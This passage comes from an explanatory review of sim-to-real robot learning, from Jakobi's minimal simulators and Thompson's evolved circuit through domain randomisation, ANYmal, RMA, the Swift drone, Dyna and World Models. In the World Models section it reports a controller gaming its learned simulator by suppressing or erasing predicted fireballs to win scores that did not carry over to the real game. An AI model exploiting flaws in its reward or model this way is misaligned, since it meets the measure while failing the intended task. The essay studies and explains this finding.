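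Jakobi's third robot had eight legs and sixteen motors. According to his *Running Across the Reality Gap*, such a robot is hard to simulate mostly when it walks badly, with legs clashing or belly dragging. When it walks well, its movement is fairly simple, so he modelled only good walking. In his simulator, the speed of each side of the robot was the sum of its legs' movements, with low legs counting for more than high ones. Even a leg in the air pushed the robot along a little, which is physically absurd, but the fastest way to move under this rule was to keep the legs going the wrong way high and the others low, which is also how to walk on a real floor. After 14 hours of computing, equivalent to 11 weeks of robot time, the controllers made the real robot walk, turn away from obstacles and back off after collisions. Jakobi gives no trial counts for these tests, so the evidence is weaker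 than for the other two robots.

Jakobi's own account shows two limits of the method. Evolution may not find a working controller if the controller has to cope with too much variation. Someone also has to know in advance what the behaviour depends on. That was easy for a corridor and possible for walking, but Jakobi accepts that for many robots and tasks the relevant physics may be neither obvious beforehand nor simpler than the rest. The method moves some of the work from the simulator to the person who chooses the base set. The monkey and bananas exercise also relied on a person's choice, but Jakobi's was tested on a real robot.

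### Thompson's circuit

Another Sussex researcher, Adrian Thompson, did without a simulator. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose many small logic cells a computer can rewire. In a corner of 10 × 10 cells, whose configuration was described by 1,800 bits, he evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone, and measured the output.

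The task is trivial with a clock, since the circuit only has to time the input, but Thompson gave it no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell passes a signal on in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the circuit performed the task without visible error, which many people had thought impossible.

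Thompson then fixed cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells mattered. He could fix all but 32 without harming the circuit. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet fixing one of these ruined the circuit. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

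Designers usually simulate such a chip by treating each cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1. Those unconnected cells would have no effect in that kind of simulation, so evolution could not have found this circuit there. Thompson notes that designing it on paper would require equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon involved, which is impractical.

Thompson's circuit is the strongest case from the period for the physical side. Brooks had described unmodelled physics mainly as a cause of failure, but the circuit made use of it. Jakobi conceded that a minimal simulation prevents evolution from exploiting anything the designer has not thought of, and he cited Thompson's work as a beautiful example of such exploitation.

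The circuit's use of physics also made it sensitive to temperature and to its location on the chip. During evolution, the chip's temperature had varied within about 5 °C of 31 °C. At 43 °C or 23.5 °C, the output was no longer steady. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the population scored almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To evolve a sturdier circuit, he planned to apply Jakobi's remedy to hardware by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Training on one real chip had made the circuit depend on that chip's peculiarities. A simulator can provide the needed variety more easily than hardware can, if its designers know what to vary.

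Thompson's result shows that real physics can contain a useful shortcut that no ordinary simulator has. Tone detection does not require this shortcut, however, because a conventional circuit with a clock can also tell the two tones apart. To use the result against disembodied intelligence, one would have to argue that general intelligence, unlike tone detection, cannot be achieved by conventional means.

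### Does the noise have to be real?

One argument against simulators is that they contain no true randomness. A computer produces its noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that computes each number from the last, so anyone who knows the formula and its current state can predict every number that follows.

This hardly matters for training a controller, which learns from the values it receives and has no practical way to tell a decent generator's output from physical noise with the same distribution. An exception is when a programmer restarts the generator from the same number in every trial. The noise then repeats and a learner can memorise it, but using a different number each time prevents this. Adding physical randomness would not solve the sonar problem either. A simulator could get it from a device that measures electrical noise, but the simulated echoes would still come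 back from the wrong place.

The difficulty is knowing what the noise is like. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps, each 1 mm too far to the left or right. If the direction is random each time, the errors mostly cancel and the robot typically ends up about 10 mm off course. If the carpet's nap pushes it to the left every time, it ends up 100 mm off. A simulator that assumed random directions would train a controller for a drift ten times smaller than the drift on the carpet.

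So a simulator is likely to leave out the structure of real errors, which can persist, depend on where the robot is, or occur together, as when a low battery slows both wheels. Jakobi dealt with persistent errors by drawing some of them at random once per trial. At the start of each gantry trial, his program chose an offset for the wheel speeds and a tilt for the camera's view, and kept both fixed until the end. This makes it possible to train a controller to cope with a bias of unknown size.

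This works for biases that someone has thought of. Jakobi knew about the warped mirror because he could look at it, but nobody would have listed Thompson's unconnected cells. The randomness argument is weak as a claim about random numbers, and considerably stronger as a claim that people building simulators don't know every effect they need to include. Even then, it gives no reason to think a simulator can't include an effect once someone has measured it.

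### Do small errors add up?

Another argument is about resolution. A simulator is always slightly wrong, and each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors might grow until the simulated future bears little resemblance to the real one. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced a reinforcement learning theorem about this, the *simulation lemma*, in work on exploration published in 2002.

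The lemma compares the value of one fixed policy in two worlds, one real and one simulated. Both worlds give the same rewards, between 0 and R_max per step. The value is the expected total reward, where each step into the future counts for a little less than the one before: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, and g is called the discount. The error e is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state in any one step, a quantity known as total variation distance. The lemma then gives

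|V_real − V_sim| ≤ g · e · R_max / (1 − g)²

The bound comes from adding up the possible loss at each step. Landing in the wrong state can reduce the total reward by at most R_max / (1 − g), the difference between earning the full reward forever and earning nothing. This happens with probability at most e, and the loss is discounted by g because it comes one step later, so a single step contributes at most g · e · R_max / (1 − g). The same error can happen at every later step, and adding up the discounted contributions divides this amount by 1 − g again.

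If g = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (e = 0.01), the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. A policy that scores 99.5 in the simulator could then score as little as 0.5 in reality, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. With e = 0.0001 the bound is 0.99, which is useful, but the simulator has to be a hundred times more accurate. A discount of 0.99 also gives a fairly short horizon, about five seconds at 20 steps a second, the rate in Zakka and colleagues' block-lifting task.

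Part of the problem is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it counts a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and so can end up misplacing more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two predictions still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − e)ᵗ. Their bound is

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ R_max / (1 − g) − R_max / (1 − g(1 − e))

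For e = 0.01 this gives about 49.7 instead of 99, and for e = 0.0001 it gives 0.98. Lobel and Parr describe a pair of worlds that reaches this bound, so no better one is possible from the same information. In one world, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. A simulator that left out such a trap would overestimate the policy's value by a factor of about two.

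The resolution argument therefore has some mathematical support, but the example works only if every error lands in the worst possible place and the agent can never recover.

Most errors in robotics are milder, and total variation is a poor measure of them. Suppose a simulator without noise puts a gripper 1 mm to the left of where the real one goes. The two predictions don't overlap, so e is 1, the same as if the simulator had put the gripper in another room. Several recent papers instead measure error by the average distance the predicted probability would have to move to match the real one. *IDEA (2026)* uses this measure to study a controller that keeps the simulated and real robots' next states close together. If the average discrepancy per step is at most d, and the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap in value is at most g · L · d / (1 − g). With d = 1 mm, L = 0.01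 per millimetre and g = 0.99, that is 0.99 out of 100. Total variation would give no guarantee for the same simulator. However, L can be very large near the edge of a table, where one more millimetre means a fall.

How far errors accumulate depends on whether later steps shrink or amplify them. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 mm and the policy's corrections leave 90% of the existing deviation. The total never exceeds 10 mm, however long the robot runs. If the existing deviation instead grows by 10% per step, the total passes a metre within 50 steps. *On Training in Imagination (2026)* proves a version of the lemma along these lines for worlds without noise. It shows that the gap in value stays proportional to the simulator's error as long as the policy and physics together do not amplify deviations too much. Even this bound is pessimistic, because the proof treats every reaction of the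 policy as enlarging the deviation, whereas feedback is meant to reduce it.

Jakobi had made the same point informally, noting that engineers had long known that self-correcting systems tolerate inaccuracy better. His gantry robot kept adjusting its course once it had found the triangle, so the simulator's error about its momentum mattered little. The robot that turned exactly 90 degrees did not correct its turns, and small errors carried it into the obstacles.

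The lemma is also pessimistic because it uses the simulator's worst error anywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning (2026)* bounds the gap by the error averaged over the situations the policy encounters. This is a formal reason why Jakobi's eight-legged robot could learn to walk in a simulator that was badly wrong about tangled legs, since a good walker never tangles its legs.

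Training in many slightly different simulators can also make a policy robust. *SPiDR (2025)* shows that, under certain assumptions, the spread among the predictions of randomised simulators puts an upper limit on how far any one of them can be from reality. A cautious policy can therefore treat disagreement among the simulators as a warning. The guarantee depends on the range of simulators, however, because an effect missing from all of them produces no disagreement.

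The lemma is too optimistic in one respect. It applies to a policy chosen in advance, but training searches for policies that score well in the simulator, and some of them will score well because of the simulator's mistakes. Lobel and Parr show that the simulator's best policy can fall short of the best real one by up to twice the bound. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity (2026)* considers a policy that has to keep some cost, such as damage, below a limit, and finds that the gap makes learning on the real system harder only if the simulator underestimates that cost. For example, a simulated floor that is too slippery may produce an overcautious robot, which is usually a smaller problem than a robot that falls because the simulated floor had too much grip.

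Feedback isn't enough for every task. A robot can steer back towards a triangle, but it can't undo dropping a glass or correct an error that its sensors don't register, as with Brooks's sonar. Tasks in which one bad contact ends the attempt are the closest to Lobel and Parr's trap. Simulators also tend to be least accurate for these tasks, and contact physics remained difficult after 2017, when researchers began to apply Jakobi's idea on a much larger scale as domain randomisation.

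## Randomised simulators and real robots, 2017 to 2023

Jakobi had randomised his simulators for small evolved networks. From 2017, researchers did much the same for deep neural networks, with far more computing power, and called it domain randomisation. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose which properties of the simulator to vary, such as friction, weight or lighting, and set a range for each.
2. Draw a random value for every property. Together, the values define one simulated world.
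3. Run the policy in that world and record the rewards.
4. Adjust the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.
5. Return to step 2, usually with thousands of worlds running at once.

If λ stands for one set of random values and V(π, λ) for the expected total reward of the policy π in that world, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[V(π, λ)]

where E is the average over everything step 2 can draw. The hope is that, with wide enough ranges, the real world will be much like one more random draw, and nobody will need to know which values it has.

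A policy can have a high average score and still fail in some simulated worlds. Suppose one policy scores 100 in nine worlds out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while a more careful policy scores 85 in all ten. Training that maximises the average score favours the first policy, which averages 90, but the robot will fail if its real surroundings resemble the tenth world.

If the ranges are wide, a walking policy that can't distinguish ice from rubber needs a gait that works on both, so it will walk more cautiously on rubber than it has to. If they are wider still, there may be no single way of acting that works throughout, and the policy learns very little. If they are too narrow, the real robot's properties may lie outside them.

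The older alternative is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and tuning the simulator until it behaves like the robot. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) object that this is slow and error-prone, and that even a well-tuned simulator lacks effects such as wear and the play between gears. Engineers can also combine the two methods by measuring a value as well as they can and then randomising around it.

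### Finding objects in a picture

Tobin's team applied randomisation only to vision. They trained a network to look at a single webcam picture of a table and output the position of one object, such as a cone or a cube. All the training pictures came from a simulator and looked nothing like a real table. The simulator covered the table, floor, robot and objects in random plain colours, gradients or check patterns, moved the lights and camera, and added up to ten other objects as distractions. Because the colours kept changing, the network had to recognise the target by its size and shape.

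The team trained networks for eight objects and tested them on 480 real pictures. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. A robot then used two of the networks to find objects in clutter and picked up the right one in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 random colourings. Leaving the distracting objects out of training raised the error on real pictures that contained such objects from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The team had expected to need a network already trained on real photographs, but with enough simulated pictures, a network trained from scratch did nearly as well.

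This is good evidence that simulated pictures don't have to be realistic, but it is little evidence about simulated physics, because an ordinary planning program moved the arm. An error of 1.5 cm is tolerable when picking up a block but too large for putting a plug into a socket.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI, where Tobin did this work, next randomised the simulator's physics too. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block on its palm. Once the block was within about 23 degrees of the target orientation, the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

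The team began with system identification. They recorded the real hand for a few minutes while each finger curled and stretched to its limits and then moved in and out repeatedly. They replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted 264 numbers, such as the friction and stiffness of each joint, to bring the simulated joint angles as close as possible to the recorded ones. Only then did they randomise, often around the fitted values:

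| Property | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% of the starting value |
| Weight of the block and of the hand's parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

The program drew these values once per trial, as Jakobi's had. It also delayed some commands by 80 milliseconds and occasionally froze the reported position of a fingertip, to imitate faults in the real equipment. It applied small random pushes to the block to represent effects nobody had modelled.

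Because the values stayed fixed during a trial, a policy with memory could infer roughly what kind of world it was in. After five seconds of handling the block, the policy's internal state could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, this policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory. Memory therefore makes wide ranges less of a problem, since the policy no longer needs one way of acting that suits every world.

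With randomisation, learning to turn the block took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without it. On OpenAI's computers, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

A policy trained without any randomisation reached a median of 0 targets on the real hand, and one trained with everything except the randomised physics reached a median of 2. The team alternated between policies during these tests, so gradual wear on the hand is unlikely to explain the difference. However, much of the reality gap remained. The policy trained with every randomisation reached a median of 50 targets in the simulator, while its ten trials on the real hand ranged from 1 target to 50.

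Some failures involved details that nobody had simulated, such as an edge of the block catching in a screw hole. When the team tried a ball instead of a block, the hand turned it only a few times in a row, perhaps because the team had not randomised anything to do with rolling.

The simulator also limited which senses the policy could use. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but these measured the pressure of a fluid, which depends on temperature and air pressure as well as on touch. The team thought the readings would be too hard to simulate and left them out. The policy relied on 16 tracking cameras around the hand, equipment that homes rarely have.

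### The Rubik's Cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges. Their training begins in a single simulated world, with values measured on the real hand. The program then picks one property, sets it to the top or bottom of its current range, and draws the others at random. If the policy's average score over enough of these tests is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range slightly at that end, and if it is below a lower threshold, the program narrows it. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

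Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. An existing program computed which faces to turn to solve the puzzle. The policy learned only to carry out the turns with one hand, which is the harder part for a robot.

To test the policies on the real robot, the team gave each one ten trials at a fixed sequence of 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed the first half of the sequence six times and all of it twice. This is harder than solving most scrambled cubes, since hardly any need as many as 26 quarter-turns. But the policy had help from a special cube with sensors inside that measured how far each face had turned. When it had to rely on cameras for this, it completed half the sequence twice and never finished.

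A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway, but this comparison favours the automatic method, whose best policy had trained for much longer. After two weeks of equal training, the automatic method averaged 3.8 successful moves and the hand-chosen ranges 1.8. The best policy averaged 26.8, so most of the improvement came in the later months of training, as the ranges kept widening.

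The block task shows the effect of wide ranges more clearly. The 2018 policy had averaged 18.8 targets in a row, but only 4.0 when the team reran it in 2019. The team suspected that changes it had made to the equipment were the cause. If so, the earlier success had depended on the simulator closely matching one particular hand as it was in 2018. The best policy with automatic ranges averaged 32.0 on the altered hand.

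### Learning the motors from the robot

Walking robots in these years also relied on randomisation, but the most informative experiment was about system identification. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium-sized dog. Its rigid parts were easy to simulate, but its motors were not, because each one drives its joint through a spring, and the electronics and software add delays.

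The team therefore learned the motors' behaviour from the robot. They made its feet move up and down in a regular rhythm while someone disturbed it by hand, and recorded all twelve motors 400 times a second. This gave more than a million samples in less than four minutes. They trained a small neural network to predict each motor's turning force from the joint's speed and the difference between its commanded and actual positions, at that moment and over the previous 0.02 seconds. The simulator used this network for the motors and ordinary physics for everything else.

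They also trained policies with two other motor models. One assumed ideal motors that respond instantly, and the other was a set of equations that the team had tuned for more than a week to match measurements of the real motors. The real robot could not take a single step without falling when it ran policies trained with either model. With policies trained with the learned motor model, it walked for five minutes without a failure and reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. It also got back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried.

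All of the policies practised entirely in simulation, so the difference came from the motor model. The equations also used real data, but the team suspects that they still got the delays wrong, whereas the network could learn the delays from four minutes of recordings. The team had also randomised the robot's weights and joint positions across 30 simulated versions, but that could not make up for a poor motor model.

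### Mud, snow and stairs

These tests took place on flat laboratory floors. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took ANYmal outdoors. Their simulator contained only hard ground, with shapes such as hills and steps, because simulators of the time modelled slipping feet and crumbling or yielding surfaces poorly. The policy had no camera and sensed only the robot's joints and the movement of its body.

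Trial and error with such limited senses did not work, so the team trained the policy in two stages. They first trained a teacher policy that received the shape of the ground, its friction and the forces on the feet from the simulator. They then trained a student policy to produce the teacher's actions from a recent history of what the real robot could sense. Meanwhile, the training program chose ground that the policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, so that practice was neither too easy nor impossible.

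The real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick plants and running water, none of which had been in the simulator. In an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, it completed four 60-minute missions without a fall or other failure of the walking policy. It could also climb steps up to 13.4 cm high while carrying a 10 kg load, which it had never done in training.

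This is strong evidence against the idea that a simulator must contain everything a robot will meet. It probably works because many disturbances affect the robot's joints in similar ways. When a foot sinks into mud or steps off a ledge, it meets firm ground later than expected, and much the same correction helps in both cases. The robot also learned to lift a trapped foot higher on the next step, a reaction that Brooks had to build into Genghis as a separate layer.

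The policy still relied on human design and data from a real robot, though. The simulator reused the motor model that Hwangbo's team had learned from that data, and the engineers supplied a basic stepping rhythm for the policy to adjust. The robot also had no cameras, so it couldn't avoid anything it hadn't yet touched, and the team says it will walk off a cliff if ordered to.

Could a robot do without the real motor data? Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, showed that at least one could. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation, and the team used it on the A1, a fairly cheap 12 kg robot from the company Unitree. They did not tune the simulator to the real robot or train on any data from it. The method works as follows:

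1. In the simulator, a walking policy receives a summary of 17 facts about its situation, including friction, load and the strength of each motor. A small network learns to compress these facts into eight numbers that are useful for walking.
2. A second network learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half-second of commands and movements. If a leg moves less than it should, for instance, the robot may be carrying a load.
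3. On the real robot, nobody can supply the 17 facts, so the second network provides its estimates ten times a second.

The first stage ran for 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 139 days of walking, and took 24 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. The real A1 then crossed sand, mud and tall grass in every trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of pebbles and cement, and in 70% on the stairs of a hiking trail, although the simulator had no stairs. Many of these percentages come from few trials (the indoor tests used five per condition), but the robot handled an impressive range of surfaces.

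Kumar and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost with ordinary domain randomisation. In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, a policy that had to work in every simulated world without identifying which one it was in succeeded 62.4% of the time. RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, and a policy given the true conditions succeeded 76.2% of the time. Half a second of experience was therefore enough for RMA to recover most of the performance lost by not having that information.

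A version that tried to estimate the 17 facts themselves did worse, at 56.5%. Several combinations of facts can produce the same movements, and a robot doesn't need to distinguish a heavy load from weak motors if both slow its legs and the remedy is the same. This qualifies the case for system identification, because working out what the policy should do sometimes doesn't require a correct description of the world.

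### The racing drone

By 2023, simulated practice combined with real measurements had brought a robot to the level of human champions in a physical sport. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a racing drone using only its onboard sensors and computer. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates.

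The policy first learned to fly in a simulator. The team then let it fly the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. From these flights they estimated how the real drone's movements differed from the simulated ones, and how far the drone's own estimate of its position was from the truth. They modelled the movement errors as fixed corrections, because these were mostly the same each time, and the position errors as random noise with the measured pattern. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy further there.

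Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and more than half of its races against each of them. An evenly matched system would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the races show that Swift was as good as the champions but not that it was better. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. It lost ten races, four because it hit a gate and four because it collided with the opponent, whose position it could not take into account.

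Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot. The human pilots had cameras with four times the frame rate and could continue racing after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do. Swift depended on the track looking much as it had when the team collected the data, so a change of lighting could make it fail. It had mastered one track, and its corrections came from data collected on that track.

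### Simulation with real data in it

Several of the best-known successes came from robots that practised in simulators built partly from real-world data. The simulator for OpenAI's hand contained 264 numbers fitted to a real hand, ANYmal's contained a motor model learned from real motors, and Swift's contained errors recorded on a real track.

This matters less than it might seem for claim (a), that a robot can learn a skill in simulation alone, because "alone" refers only to the policy's own practice. The policies for the hand and ANYmal practised only in simulation. Swift is a borderline case because its policy flew the real track, and records of those flights shaped its further training. That is close to learning from real experience, with the simulator as an intermediate step.

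The hybrids do count against the stronger claim that a good enough physics engine makes real data unnecessary. ANYmal could not take a step until its simulator included a motor model learned from recordings of the real motors. The hybrids count equally against the claim that robots need to do most of their learning in the world, since four minutes of recordings were enough to model the motors, while learning to walk took hundreds of millions of simulated steps. RMA shows that such recordings are not always needed, but its robot, the A1, has different motors, so this doesn't show that ANYmal could have walked without them.

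### Why handling objects is harder

By 2021, robots that had learned to walk in simulation were crossing streams and rubble, while the best-known robot hand dropped its cube in most attempts. The main reason for the difference is the physics of contact.

A drone in flight touches only air, and the forces on it mostly change smoothly. If the simulator misplaces it by a millimetre, the forces are nearly the same, and the policy can correct its course. Contact forces change abruptly. If two hard surfaces push back with 100 newtons for every millimetre they press into each other, a simulator that misplaces a fingertip by 0.1 mm gets the force wrong by 10 newtons, more than three times the weight of a 300-gram cup.

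Friction adds a threshold, because an object stays in the grip only as long as the sideways force on each finger is no greater than the friction coefficient times the force with which the finger squeezes. If two fingers each squeeze the cup with 4 newtons and the coefficient is 0.5, they can support 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons, which is enough for the cup's 2.9. If the coefficient is 30% lower, at 0.35, they can support only 2.8 newtons, and the cup slides out. The lower limit of OpenAI's friction range was also a 30% reduction. A policy can allow for lower friction by making the fingers squeeze harder, but this may crush a paper cup.

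Fingertips and objects also change shape. A soft fingertip flattens against a block, and the flattened area resists twisting, unlike a single point of contact. OpenAI's simulator treated fingertips and objects as rigid, and Andrychowicz and colleagues considered such effects difficult or impossible to reproduce in that type of simulator. The Rubik's Cube adds another complication, because a slightly misaligned face prevents the neighbouring faces from turning.

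Walking involves contact too, and Kumar and colleagues list contact forces and soft ground among the reasons walking policies trained in simulation fail on real robots. But walking tolerates errors better. A walking robot can use many different footholds, doesn't have to move the ground into a particular position, and has a chance to correct each step with the next. A hand turning a cube has to bring it to a particular position while several fingers touch it at once, and dropping the cube ends the attempt.

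Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a similar explanation in 2025 for why walking and flying transferred first. Handling objects depends on contact, friction and tiny deformations, and errors of less than a millimetre can make it fail.

### Simulated contact in 2026

Zero-shot transfer is now common enough for walking that researchers can concentrate on other problems. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026), for example, is mainly about saving energy. Its method replaces much of the usual complicated reward with limits on what the robot may do and a penalty for energy use. Compared with a conventional reward, it cut the energy needed to travel a given distance by 56% while coping with similar terrain, and the policy ran on a real four-legged robot without further training.

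Simulating soft objects is possible in 2026 but slow. The surgical simulator CRESSim-Neo runs about 230 times slower with a soft body than on its simplest rigid task. Randomisation lengthens training further because it multiplies the experience a policy needs, by about 33 for OpenAI's block. Developers can save time by simplifying contact, as Zakka's team did in 2025 by ignoring most collisions. Some manipulation policies of 2026, including the one that carries liquid, transfer to real robots without any training on real data, so contact does not always prevent transfer.

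Faster computers will speed up simulation, but they won't help designers find out what to simulate. It made sense to spend four minutes recording ANYmal's motors because the robot uses the same motors everywhere. A robot that tidies kitchens will keep encountering cups, cloths and pieces of fruit that nobody has measured. Its designers can train it on a very wide range of simulated object properties and accept some clumsiness, or they can try to do for objects what RMA does for the ground, so that the robot learns how slippery a cup is from the first moments of holding it. The second approach is more promising, but the robot could break the cup before it has learned how to hold it.

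## Simulation as planning and imagination, 1990 to 2026

ANYmal, Swift and OpenAI's robot hand practised in simulators and then worked without them. Another view is that an agent should have its own internal simulator and use it to try actions before taking them. The agent gets its facts from the real world and uses the simulator to learn more from each one.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early version of this idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He wrote that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. He compared this to engineering, where a model is cheaper and faster than the real thing. The designers of the liner Queen Mary tested a model ship in a tank, and engineers choose between bridge designs without building each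 one and sending a train over it.

An agent needs a reasonably accurate model to benefit from this. In the monkey and bananas exercise, programmers wrote the model by hand, and Brooks objected that they had done the hard part themselves. His objection does not apply to an agent that learns its model from experience.

### Dyna

The computer scientist Richard Sutton built such agents around 1990 and called the design Dyna. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, describes a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. In a simple version, the agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every state, which estimates the total reward that will follow. It then repeats this loop:

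1. Look up the current state and choose an action, usually the one with the highest value so far.
2. Take the action in the real world, and observe the reward and the next state.
3. Set the action's value to the reward plus g times the value of the best action in the next state, where g is the discount.
4. Store the result in the model: this action in this state gave this reward and led to that state.
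5. Pick a state and action from memory, get the result from the model instead of the world, and update the value as in step 3. Do this several times.
6. Return to step 1.

Suppose a robot is at A in a corridor, with B, C and a charger to its right. All values start at 0, and g is 0.9. The robot wanders from A to B and from B to C, without reward. It then takes a real step from C to the charger and gets a reward of 1, so "right from C" is now worth 1. The values for A and B are still 0, because the robot updated them before the value for C changed.

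In its first imagined step, the robot draws "right from B" from memory, and the model returns "C, no reward". The new value for B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The robot next draws "right from A", which leads to B, and the value for A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot knows the whole route after one trip. Without imagined steps, it would have needed a second trip to learn the value for B and a third for A. If it had drawn A before B, the value for A would have stayed at 0 until the robot drew A again, which is why Dyna agents usually take many imagined steps for each real one.

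Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, notes that the learned models can be "ofttimes incorrect". Real steps correct some of these mistakes automatically. If someone blocks the corridor between B and C, the robot still goes that way because of its learned values, runs into the obstacle and updates the model. The opposite mistake, where the model lists an open passage as blocked, can last much longer because the robot has no reason to go there and find out unless it sometimes explores.

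Dyna also avoided Shakey's slowness, because the agent acts by looking up a value in a table and never has to wait for planning. Weiser and Lima, in *An Integrated Learning, Planning and Reacting Algorithm*, ran Dyna on a real mobile robot that detected obstacles with sonar and estimated its position from its own movements, both sources of error that Brooks had warned about. A table doesn't work with camera images, though, because a robot almost never receives exactly the same image twice.

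### Training inside a dream

Neural networks removed that limit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. Their agent has three parts:

- V, for vision, compresses each picture into 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, takes those numbers, the player's action and a running summary of what came before. It predicts a range of possible next pictures, in compressed form, and whether the player is about to die.
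- C, the controller, chooses the action. It has only 1,088 adjustable parameters, compared with about 6 million in V and M together.

They recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random, and trained V and then M on the recordings. They then disconnected the game and gave the controller M's prediction as its next observation. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find controllers that survived as long as possible in this "dream", and put the best one into the real game. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the player survives for more than 750 steps on average.

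In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped M from ever producing a fireball. In other runs, its movements made a fireball vanish as it started to form. Neither can happen in Doom. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." M had learned from random play, so its predictions were poor in situations that random play rarely reached, and evolution favoured controllers that reached them. The controller also received M's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

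The remedy was to make the dream less predictable. M assigns a probability to each possible future, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the program picks an unlikely one.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

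At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the dream never fired, whatever the player did. The controller got a nearly perfect score in the dream but did slightly worse in the real game than a player moving at random, who survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than Doom, because fireballs took unpredictable paths and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that could cope with this did better in the real game than in the dream. At 1.30, the dream was too hard to learn much from.

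The Sussex experiments on the Khepera had also shown that a simulator can have too little noise or too much. Learned simulators have the same problem, and someone still has to find a suitable temperature by trying the controllers in the real game. Results at the best temperature still varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. The real game is itself a computer program with fixed rules, so the experiment shows how training in a learned simulator can go wrong more clearly than it shows that such training works for robots.

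In a racing game, M was useful even when the controller practised in the game itself rather than in a dream. A controller that received only V's compressed picture wobbled around the track and scored 632 points on average. A controller that also received M's internal state, which contains information about what is likely to happen next, averaged 906.

Ha and Schmidhuber expected recordings of random play to be enough only for simple tasks, because a random player never reaches most of the world in a harder game. For harder games they proposed a loop, essentially Dyna with neural networks, in which the trained controller plays the real game, the new recordings improve M, and the controller trains again in the improved dream.

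### Robots that learned by imagining

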